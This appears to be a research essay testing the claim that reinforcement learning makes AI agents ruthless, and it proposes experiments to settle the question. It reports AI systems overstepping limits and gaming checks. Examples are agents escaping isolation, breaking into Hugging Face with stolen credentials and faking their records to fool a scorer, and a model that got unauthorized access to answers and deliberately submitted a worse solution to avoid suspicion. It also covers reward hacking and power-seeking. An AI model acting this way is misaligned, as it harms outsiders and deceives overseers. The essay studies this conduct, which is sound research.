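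Byrnes sees a challenge to his own view in the fact that humans evolved to love. He thinks a very smart person who ruthlessly pursued having many grandchildren would have more of them than someone who simply fell in love, because the ruthless person could copy any behavior that worked. He answers that evolution had no way to build such an abstract goal into a brain, and that people plan too poorly to rely on calculation alone. For example, people who can't feel pain often injure themselves, even though they know the consequences. The commenter replied that some people are sociopaths, so evolution could have made more of us that way and didn't. This is a good reply to Byrnes's first answer, since evolution only had to leave out concern for others to make people ruthless.

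Byrnes's second answer is more persuasive, but it wouldn't apply early in training, when an AI also plans badly. Caring about its judges might then earn the AI more reward than trying to fool them. That concern might not last, because undetected lies could weaken it, as they did in the robot. But Byrnes's account assumes that the agent never stops learning. If developers froze an AI's weights before it had lost much of its concern, it would keep what remained.

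### Could developers repeat what evolution did?

Byrnes also replies that evolution tried many reward functions on many brains and kept those that worked, while AI developers write a reward function by hand and train an agent with it. He therefore thinks it doesn't matter whether selection would favor a kind reward function, because no one is running that selection. He says developers can't afford to, since even one large training run is expensive. He cites researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of all the computation brains have done over the history of life, which he converts to roughly a quadrillion times what it would take to train GPT-5.

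This describes standard practice well, but developers don't have to repeat all of evolution. Breeders domesticated animals without knowing which circuits made them friendly. *The selfish machine* calls guided selection the most important difference between the evolution of AI and biological evolution, with domestication as an example. Developers can likewise compare several versions of a model, drop those that behave badly and change the training recipe. They could also test thousands of reward functions on small agents first, although a function that made a small agent kind might fail in a much more capable one.

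Breeders had an advantage over AI developers because their animals already had social instincts that varied from one animal to the next. Byrnes accepts that developers can search over a few adjustable settings of a reward function, but he expects that, with present knowledge, every agent in such a search would be ruthless. If he is right, developers would have no non-ruthless agents to select.

Even if some of the agents were kind, developers would have to identify them. Suppose one training recipe in 1,000 produces an agent that really cares about people, and all such agents pass a test that a tenth of ruthless agents also pass. Only about 1 percent of the agents that pass would then really care about people. If one recipe in ten produced such an agent, the share would be about 53 percent. So selection could work well if the starting agents often care about people, as language models might,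 but it would do little if they are the kind Byrnes has in mind. Repeating the test would help only if the ruthless agents that passed once did not keep passing for the same reason.

### Dependence, power and outsiders

People also have selfish reasons to be decent. Human children depend on others for many years, and most adults would struggle to survive alone. This dependence may explain why evolution favored concern for others, but it could also mean that people only appear to care. To separate real concern from self-interest, Byrnes imagines an elderly woman named Alice, alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard. No one will ever know what Alice does. He predicts that more than 90 percent of people in her position would comfort the daughter rather than leave her and wash the dishes, or hurt her out of curiosity.

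Byrnes is surely right about Alice, and the example shows that people can care about someone for that person's own sake, though it doesn't show how far such concern extends. The commenter he addressed it to agreed that intrinsic concern exists, but thought it was weak compared with other incentives, and pointed out that many people decide not to look after their aging parents.

Another commenter said that even people who aren't sociopaths are often ruthless when they have a lot of power and can get away with it. If so, human decency is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might have far more power than any person. Byrnes said the obvious place to look was the history of people with absolute power, but gave no opinion on what it shows. That history would be hard to interpret, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek and win such power.

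Commenters pointed to how people treat outsiders, citing colonial atrocities, factory farming and species that people liked but drove to extinction. Byrnes replied that a person who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not ruthless in his sense. This is correct under the definition used here, since a slaveholder who loves his children has intrinsic concern for someone. A ruthless agent would hurt an enemy only when that was useful, whereas human cruelty can even require caring how the enemy feels and wanting them to feel bad.

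Under this distinction, humans can be cruel and still be a counterexample, because their cruelty doesn't show that they lack concern altogether. But the distinction also makes the example less reassuring, because an AI with a humanlike reward function might care deeply about other AIs and treat people as people have treated farm animals. Byrnes agrees that an AI could be callous or cruel to humans without being ruthless.

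### What remains of the claim

If Byrnes is right about the brain, humans are a counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning always produces ruthlessness. He can still defend the narrower claim that it does so with the reward functions people know how to write. The dispute is then less about whether search makes agents ruthless and more about whether anyone can write a reward function that prevents it. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, and the human example supports him, but it is much weaker evidence that developers already have one.

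The narrower claim is also easier to test, because a single reward function that reliably produced concern in a capable agent would refute it. The artificial conscience in the MACHIAVELLI games is a primitive candidate, but the agents it restrained were far simpler than the ones Byrnes has in mind.

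## What language models trained with reinforcement learning have shown

Language models understand people far better than any game-playing agent does, and developers now train them with a great deal of reinforcement learning. But they learned most of what they know by imitating human text. When a language model lies or cheats, it may have learned to do so from the reward, but it may also be copying people or have made a mistake. Only misbehavior learned from the reward bears directly on Byrnes's prediction.

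### How much of the behavior comes from reward

Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, or short piece of text, that it predicts, while in RLVR it gets one reward for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. Byrnes compares the two in bits, counting one bit for each doubling of the chance of success. In his made-up example, imitation raises a model's chance of completing a task from about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, a gain of 322 bits, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent, a gain of about 10 bits.

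Byrnes also points to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Automatic checks usually score only the answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. He would expect a model completely transformed by reinforcement learning to write something like random tokens, but today's models mostly still write recognizable language. One commenter objected that mathematicians also write up their insights in ordinary words, however they reached them. Byrnes agreed that a model could acquire some new ways of thinking while its reasoning stayed readable, but doesn't think it could change completely.

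Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original model could usually solve any problem it could solve after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), given up to about 1,000 tries. The same year, Liu and colleagues reported in their ProRL paper that longer training produced a model that always solved some problems the original never solved. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new ability. If a problem takes 20 correct steps and the original model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it succeeds in 36 percent of attempts without having learned any new kind of step. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*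 (2026) takes a middle position, that reinforcement learning can create abilities when search, interaction or new information lets the model reach solutions it would almost never have produced before.

All of this is about ability, and it doesn't answer the objection that a little information can change a model's goals. The robot that imitates housekeepers hides a spill one time in fifty. Raising that to 49 times in fifty multiplies the probability by 49, which is only 5.6 bits by Byrnes's measure.

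Byrnes says current models are not always ruthless but are "somewhat like that sometimes". He thinks that if a small amount of reinforcement learning already does this, more of it is a bad sign. He contrasts recent models with the Bing chatbot of 2023, which he says had no reinforcement learning. It misbehaved badly, but in a very human way, whereas he thinks recent models misbehave in ruthless pursuit of a goal. The contrast is suggestive, but these models differ in many other ways. Comparing versions of one model trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning would be more informative.

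### A model that follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made that comparison using early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know how far each version did whatever it believed would be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Ordinary behavior can't reveal this, because a model that pursues a good score and a model that pursues what its developers want will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

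The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
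|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the supposed reward grew from 16 percentage points to 78. To check whether later versions were simply absorbing documents better, the researchers used 14 coding evaluations and harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. When the documents set the grader's preferences against those of users or OpenAI's leadership, later versions sided with the grader more. Better absorption should also have made them more sensitive to what other people wanted, but the results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other.

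Of the language model experiments covered here, this one comes closest to meeting the definition of ruthlessness. The late version of the model usually kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and usually broke it when it believed dishonesty would be. Confusion can't easily explain this, because random mistakes wouldn't follow what the model believed the grader wanted. A narrow habit of cheating can't explain it either, because the model's behavior reversed when its beliefs did. Imitation is a less plausible explanation than usual, since the behavior changed during reinforcement learning.

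This result still doesn't show that the model is indifferent to people. The broken promise hurt nobody, and a model might treat the grader's preference as the best guide to what the task requires. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to certain kinds of situation, so a model could follow graders when it writes code and care about users when it chats with them. The experiment also doesn't show that training made the model break more promises overall. The documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version whichever party they said preferred honesty, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any documents.

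The researchers report a similar pattern in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the ordinary model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average. In versions that other researchers had trained to reward hack, the shift was 86 points. (Reward hacking is the usual name for specification gaming in language models, such as cheating on the tests that check a model's code.) Training the model to cheat thus made its behavior depend more on the grader's supposed preferences in tests that it had not trained on.

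With this method, a model that sees through the setup can appear less interested in reward than it is, as Højmark and colleagues illustrate with the models' own reasoning. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another identified the stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both would count as loyal to people, although the first was following a grader it had imagined. The researchers put the beliefs into documents instead of the prompt partly to avoid this problem, but it can still occur.

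Their paper also cites a more worrying case from Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was trying not to get caught, as Byrnes would predict. But a single case can't show how often this happens. The model may also have learned the trick from human text, since people who cheat on exams use it too.

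### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Byrnes expects reward to wear away a trained character even if developers keep renewing it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on a small scale. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a model should behave, and trained gpt-oss-20b to follow it. The rules included avoiding harm, never gaming an evaluation, and preferring certain cheeses. The cheese preference made it easy to check that the training had worked. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

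In one experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten as math problems. Without character training, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The models with character training reached 60 percent by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the share was 65 percent after 120 steps, so the continued rewards slowed the change but didn't stop it.

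The second experiment used coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. On one set of test tasks, the cheating rate of the model without character training rose from 3 percent to 38 percent. The models with character training also learned to cheat, and mixing in more training on the constitution didn't reduce the cheating.

These results support Byrnes's view that a trained character changes when reward strongly favors different behavior. They don't show that this happens by default, because in the first experiment the researchers deliberately rewarded harmful answers. The coding tasks are closer to what could happen to a developer by accident, since it is hard to make every task impossible to cheat on. Results are more mixed for training that doesn't directly oppose the model's character. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened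 only slightly under further reinforcement learning for capabilities, and another in which some effects of earlier alignment training disappeared.

The change was also fairly narrow. After the first experiment, the model without character training gave harmful answers to a few more requests written as code, but to hardly any more plain requests or requests that began with "Hypothetically". The models with character training still cheated less than the original model on a set of simple writing tasks. This pattern is evidence against general confusion, but it doesn't show whether the models still cared about people and had learned an exception, or were indifferent and had learned which behavior was rewarded in each setting. The researchers had penalized harmful answers to plain requests, so even a ruthless model would have refused those.

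Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models with character training argued in their written reasoning that their rules didn't apply. One reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". The model without character training argued this way in only 34 percent of cases and often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem. The excuses may be a sign that the rules still influenced the models with character training, since people who make excuses usually feel some pull from the rule they are breaking, and a ruthless agent doesn't need an excuse when nobody is checking. But the researchers had earlier taught these models to consider the constitution as they reasoned, so the excuses may be a habit left over from that training. Any influence the rules still had was too weak to prevent the harmful answers.

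It is hard to predict which models will learn harmful behavior. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studied Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning in environments they could exploit. Models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started at zero on a measure of harmful exploitation, but their scores differed widely after training. Whether safety training helped or hurt depended on the design of the environment. So a claim about what reinforcement learning does by default has to specify the environment as well as the algorithm.

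### Villains learned from text

A model that learns one kind of bad behavior sometimes starts behaving badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 experiments at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on open reward hacking led to misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. Byrnes could say that the reward had strengthened ruthlessness itself. The main rival explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character, called personas, during pretraining, and that rewarding a model for cheating makes it more likely to act like the sort of character who cheats and does other bad things too.

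The robot that imitates housekeepers shows how this could work. Suppose one housekeeper in 100 is dishonest and hides half of all spills, while the honest ones hide one spill in 100. If the robot's only evidence is that a housekeeper has just hidden a spill, the chance that the housekeeper is dishonest is about 34 percent. After two hidden spills, it is about 96 percent. A robot that has come to predict a dishonest housekeeper will also predict theft, although nobody rewarded it for stealing.

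If this account is right, it should also matter how trainers present the cheating. If the owner says, "Today, please hide the juice under the rug," honest housekeepers will hide it as readily as dishonest ones, so hiding it is no sign of dishonesty and the robot should not come to expect theft. Developers do something similar with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model in the training prompt that the hack is acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, have studied this technique. According to Højmark and colleagues, it partly prevents the bad behavior from spreading but can still have undesirable effects.

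If the same hack earns the same reward but leads to less misbehavior elsewhere when the prompt permits it, then the reward alone doesn't determine what the model learns. This is a problem for the view that rewarding exploitation leads directly to indifference. Byrnes could reply that a permitted hack breaks no rule, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model to break rules when it can get away with it. Both accounts therefore predict some benefit from permitting the hack. They differ more clearly about a model that already understands it may hack and then gets a large reward for harming someone.

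Some forms of the reframing have failed. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Jose and Stastny (2026) in which documents that described reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model had learned to hack. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave a model misaligned only when certain contextual triggers are present. A developer who tests the model only without those triggers could wrongly conclude that the intervention had worked.

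Some evidence for personas comes from fine-tuning on bad examples without reinforcement learning. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models became more harmful after such training and rated themselves as more harmful. When researchers retrained the models to behave well, both measures fell again, partly or completely. This is consistent with the models having adopted a villainous persona. A ruthless model that could gain by seeming safe would have a reason not to describe itself as harmful, so openly villainous answers are poor evidence of ruthlessness.

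The length of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment in the open models it examined usually appeared only after the model had learned at least three-quarters of its task. For the larger GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate avoided 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. These results also come from fine-tuning, so they may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But they are a reason to check whether an alarming result came from the reward or from training for too long.

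Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that the effects of bad training can spread well beyond a narrow hack. It doesn't show that the resulting model is ruthless, because a model imitating a villain would look much the same in most of these tests. Imitation may not be reassuring, though, since a capable model that consistently acted like a ruthless character would be dangerous regardless of why it did so.

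### Mistakes with and without a direction

A ruthless agent that pursues a goal should fail its designers in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent language models' errors are. They split the average squared error into bias squared, which reflects a steady tendency to err in one direction, and variance, which reflects inconsistency. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

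Suppose the household robot sets two plates too far left, one by 4 centimeters and the other by 2. Its average error is 3 centimeters, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 1 and its error-incoherence is 10 percent. It seems to be aiming at the wrong place. If it instead sets one plate 4 centimeters too far left and the other 2 centimeters too far right, its total squared error is the same, but its squared bias is 1, its variance is 9 and its error-incoherence is 90 percent, because it is mostly clumsy.

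The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from inconsistency. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, but that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents similar to industrial ones than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

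This is evidence that confusion explains many failures. It bears much less on ruthlessness, because most of the tasks required a correct answer and gave the model no chance to gain by hurting anyone. In the coding tasks, the score depended on which tests the model's code passed, so a cheat that passed them all would have counted as no error. The researchers believe that none of their tasks had a badly specified reward. They worry that where a reward is badly specified, errors in the training objective would come to dominate as models improve, and Byrnes's argument is about those cases. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and by July 2026 newer ones had kept up a joint project for days.

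### The Hugging Face intrusion

That month, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers study what happened. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

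About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because the flaw they had to exploit didn't work. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret code as proof that it had broken in. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject codes obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on the check of their records, so submitting the codes would have been enough to pass.

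The agents used strangers' login credentials, broke into a company that had nothing to do with their task and compromised OpenAI's own systems. According to METR, they recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They could have reported that their tasks were impossible instead. This kind of exploitation therefore counts as evidence of indifference to the people affected. The incident is also a real example of power-seeking, because the agents acquired credentials and administrator access to help them reach their goal.

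A general failure to understand the situation is therefore a poor explanation of the agents' behavior, even though they were wrong about the scorer. Their aim was narrow, but they went beyond the usual narrow reward hacking, such as special-casing a test, by inventing new means and using them against outsiders. Confusion could more easily explain another incident that Khursheed and colleagues mention, in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. That model may have been mistaken, or it may have been making an excuse.

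### What the agents wanted

OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. These descriptions suggest an agent that tries to pass the evaluation and gives little weight to anyone in its way, which is close to what Byrnes predicts.

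But the desire to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. METR found that they joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others information. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done that. If the agents cared about one another for their own sake, they were not ruthless as defined here, though that would not have made their actions any better for Hugging Face.

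The agents may have given up less than it appears. Recruiters on the message board sought out agents that had little of their budget left, or that had already seen a code and so believed they couldn't pass. One recruiter told such an agent that it would lose no scoring value by helping. When an agent has nothing to lose, its sacrifice is little evidence of generosity. Agents may also not distinguish sharply between their own success and that of a copy of themselves, in which case helping a peer would be another way of pursuing their own goal.

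Imitation is harder to rule out. Human text contains many stories of hackers who work in teams, share tools and put loyalty to the group above the law. The agents greeted one another with excitement, took on roles and pressed each other to keep commitments, much as people in those stories do. The task also encouraged this behavior by asking them to break into software. An agent could have joined because it gave no weight to Hugging Face's interests, or because everyone around it was joining. If ruthless agents would join 95% of the time and agents that follow the crowd would join 90% of the time, one agent's decision to join favors ruthlessness by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. Seven hundred such decisions provide less evidence than seven hundred independent ones would, because only two models were involved and each agent could read what the others had written.

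The agents' attempts to tamper with their records are similarly ambiguous. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering, and about 7 percent succeeded in faking part of what their records showed. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also stated their plans openly in their written reasoning. An agent scheming against its developers would probably have been more careful, so this looks more like cheating on a test than a plot against OpenAI. METR suggests the agents may have learned not to worry about what they write in their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

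Reinforcement learning may also have taught the agents to use the message board. OpenAI traces similar behavior to training in May, when agents faced tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The research model that drove most of the July attack was trained while this unintended board and internet access were available. If an agent got what it needed that way and then finished its task, the reward would have strengthened both asking for help and getting around the restrictions. That would support Byrnes's account of how ordinary training produces rule-breaking, but nobody has shown publicly that it happened. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators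 to determine whether such misbehavior goes back to particular reinforcement learning runs.

### Who was counted

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined the attack. Neither figure gives the chance that a typical agent would attack an outsider. Most of the agents never found the board, and we don't know what they would have done if they had. The 533 had mostly come to the board looking for a way to cheat, so a high rate among them is less surprising.

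At least one agent refused to take part after working out what another was doing and calling it malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong. So the models didn't always disregard outsiders' interests, but one refusal among hundreds of agents shows how weak that restraint was in this setting.

Gaps in the public record could make these agents look more or less ruthless than they are. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, too many to analyze without relying heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not run the main research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. A reader on LessWrong criticized OpenAI for demanding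 such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The record also overrepresents dramatic cases, because a break-in gets an investigation and hundreds of headlines, while nobody publishes a report about the thousands of agents that gave up on an impossible task.

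## How to design a test that could settle the question

METR's investigators had to work out after the fact why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Researchers planning an experiment can instead choose circumstances in which a ruthless agent and a caring one would probably act differently. An agent's behavior is evidence only to the extent that its likelihood ratio differs from 1, so a good test moves that ratio as far from 1 as possible.

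### When good behavior counts for little

If a household robot is rewarded with a button press for every breakfast it brings its owner, it will bring breakfast whether it is caring or ruthless. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore 1, whether we observe one breakfast or a thousand.

Byrnes argues that powerful AIs need to care about us, even though laws and markets would at first make cooperation the best way for them to get what they want. He points out that people want a housemate or business partner whose kindness is real, because circumstances may change and make betrayal profitable. He expects this to happen with AIs once they are so numerous and capable that they could run the world without us. Cooperation that is profitable therefore doesn't prove that an AI cares about us, nor is it evidence that the AI is ruthless, since either kind would cooperate.

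A more useful test removes the incentive to behave well. Suppose a robot can gain something by hurting a stranger, apparently without anyone finding out. Suppose also that ruthless robots would do it 80 percent of the time and caring ones 2 percent of the time. A harmful act is then 40 times as likely to come from a ruthless robot as from a caring one, if both kinds are equally common, and restraint is about 5 times as likely to come from a caring one. To get ratios like these, researchers must make sure the robot understands that the stranger will be hurt and has another decent way to do its job. The robot must also have no reason to think its owner approves, because otherwise it may hurt the stranger out of obedience.

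### Three findings that would surprise Byrnes

The three findings that Byrnes said could confuse him come from the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He was describing what it would take for reinforcement learning to make the effects of pretraining irrelevant.

A non-psychopathic model trained from random weights with RLVR alone would "definitely" confuse him. Training an ordinary language model this way is impractical because a model with random weights writes random text, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

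Researchers who train small language agents therefore usually start with text. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model when a second model could answer a question using only the first one's summary of a passage. Even the version they trained from scratch first learned from 70 million tokens of text, and none of their experiments improved a model's grammar. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) had more success with agents of under 50 million parameters. Late in training, one of them averaged 14.3 achievements in the game Crafter, against 12 for a much larger model, but it had started by imitating that model. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) wouldn't qualify either, because it applies reinforcement learning to human text.

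A company may eventually try this at full scale. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. An agent like the one he wants would be an excellent test of Byrnes's claim, but a dangerous one if Byrnes is right.

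Researchers could run a smaller version of this test now. They would train one network to predict what people do, freeze it, and connect it to an agent whose policy and critic start from random weights. The agent would then know a lot about people without having learned to act like them, which Byrnes believes is also true of the human brain. The predictor might still pass on some human values, since a network that has learned from human text probably represents cruelty and kindness differently. A kind agent would be more informative than a ruthless one, because both Byrnes and the optimists who credit pretraining for the decency of language models would expect a ruthless agent here.

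Byrnes would "probably" be confused if a model stayed decent after reinforcement learning had made its written reasoning unrecognizable in any language. This test is easier to attempt, because developers can stop rewarding readable language. Sorokin and colleagues compared plain reinforcement learning with a version that also kept the agent's language close to its teacher's, starting both from the same checkpoint. A similar experiment could compare how agents trained in these two ways treat other people. Researchers would also have to show that the model was using the unreadable text to think. If they replaced the text with random tokens and the model succeeded just as often, it was not, and the text's strangeness would mean little. They would have to judge the model by its conduct, since they couldn't read its reasons.

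Byrnes says he would only "maybe" be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the original model had about a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing. Nobody could draw enough samples to check this. Calculating the probability of one successful answer doesn't help, because a 1,000-token answer with an average probability of 1/2 per token has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, even if the model can easily solve the problem in other words. Researchers could instead measure how often the original model completes each stage of a problem. If it completed each of 20 necessary stages about once in 100,000 attempts, its chance of completing them all would be about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. But Byrnes also requires that "arbitrarily fancy sampling techniques" wouldn't help, and nobody can try them all. Even a result that met both conditions would show only that reinforcement learning had added abilities,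 and it would count against ruthlessness only if the model also stayed decent.

### A matched experiment

Researchers could get evidence sooner from a controlled experiment on a simulated street, described in text like the MACHIAVELLI games. Each agent runs one house and earns reward only when the house's owner presses an approve button. The neighbor next door can be hurt, lose money or go hungry. The simulator records what happens to him, but his welfare never affects the reward. After mopping, for instance, the agent can carry the dirty water to the drain or save time by pouring it over the neighbor's steps, where it will freeze overnight.

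During training, half of the agents would never be able to gain by hurting the neighbor. The other half could do so in one task in 1,000, because Byrnes expects real trainers to miss some violations. If only the second group became harmful, this would suggest that agents learn harm from being rewarded for it, not from reinforcement learning as such.

Before the main test, the researchers would check that each agent understands that ice can hurt people. If an agent plans with a world model, they could read what the model predicts for the next morning. They could also reward a copy of the agent for keeping the neighbor safe. If the copy learned to do this within a few attempts, the original probably already knew how ice hurts people. An agent that failed both checks would be useless for the main test, since it might harm the neighbor out of ignorance.

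The agents would otherwise differ in only one respect at a time:

- **Share of reinforcement learning.** All the agents would start from the same pretrained model, and some would get more reinforcement learning than others. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows that researchers can separate the effects of these stages on reasoning by using synthetic tasks. More reinforcement learning also tends to make an agent more capable, so the researchers should compare agents that are equally good at housework as well as agents with equal amounts of training.
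- **Reward function.** One group would have only the approve button. A second would also have an artificial conscience like the one in MACHIAVELLI, and a third would have a reward that depends partly on the agent's thoughts.
- **Planning horizon.** With γ = 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly matter to an agent, while with γ = 0.999 it would plan over thousands of steps. A ruthless agent with a short horizon might still pour water on the steps, but it would have less reason to gain control of the street. This comparison would therefore help separate indifference from power-seeking.

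Before anyone trained the agents, both sides would publish the probability they gave to each possible result. If Byrnes gave widespread harm a 90 percent chance and a critic gave it 15 percent, widespread harm would favor Byrnes's view by 6 to 1, and little harm would favor the critic's by 8.5 to 1. Publishing the predictions first would also make it harder for either side to explain away a surprise, which matters because Byrnes says he might puzzle over a confusing result and find some way to make sense of it.

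In the main test, the researchers would vary how much the agent gained from pouring water on the steps and whether anyone seemed to be watching. The following invented figures show why they need both variations:

| Kind of agent | Harm pays, nobody seems to watch | Harm pays, owner watches | Harm pays nothing, nobody seems to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | 90% | 5% | 1% |
| Caring | 3% | 1% | 1% |
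| Confused | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Imitating a villain | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Ruthless, and recognizes the test | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A high rate of harm in the first column isn't enough to distinguish a ruthless agent from one that imitates a villain. The other columns help distinguish them, because a ruthless agent has no reason to hurt anyone when it gains nothing by doing so. But an agent that recognizes the test would produce almost the same results as a caring one.

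The researchers could also estimate how much an agent cares. In the vase example, c was the reward that a robot would give up to avoid lying. To measure c here, the researchers would gradually raise the gain from pouring the water on the steps. A robot with c = 0.7 would carry the water to the drain until the gain passed 0.7 of a button press, while a ruthless robot would pour it on the steps for any gain. They could then repeat the test with more capable agents to find out whether c shrinks as planning improves.

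*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) already uses some of these controls. The researchers put seven language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them tasks they could finish without taking extra power. Other models judged whether they took it anyway, for example by secretly adding a key that would let them back in later. The researchers varied whether a model faced termination for a low score and whether it knew someone would look for shortcuts. After correcting for the judges' errors, they estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5 percent per model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected this every time.

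That last check shows that the judges could recognize open power-seeking, but they might miss it in a model that was trying to hide it. A better check would use an agent trained to be ruthless and discreet. The low rates are also weak evidence against ruthlessness, because a ruthless model had only a modest reason to take extra access if it could finish its task without it. Azarm and colleagues report that specification gaming and resistance to changes in a model's goals were more pronounced.

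### Results that would support or refute the claim

Byrnes's claim has two parts. He says that ordinary reward functions make a capable agent ruthless, and that nobody knows how to write one that doesn't. The main possible results of the experiment would affect these parts differently:

| Result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Agents harm the neighbor only when it pays and nobody seems to watch, and do so more after more reinforcement learning, even if training never rewarded harm | Strongly supports the first part |
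| Only agents that profited from harm in training go on to cause it | Weakens the first part, which would then depend on how often trainers miss violations |
| Agents cause equal harm whatever they gain and whoever is watching | Gives no support, because confusion is a better explanation |
| Agents with only the approve button give up substantial reward to protect the neighbor, at every level of capability | Refutes the first part for the agents tested |
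| Only agents with a special reward function do so | Supports the first part and refutes the second for the agents tested |

The experiment should include agents that began as language models and agents whose policies began from random weights. If only those that began as language models protected the neighbor, pretraining would be the likely reason. That would be good news for developers who build on language models, but it wouldn't refute Byrnes's claim about agents that learn to act from reward alone.

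### What a thousand harmless runs prove

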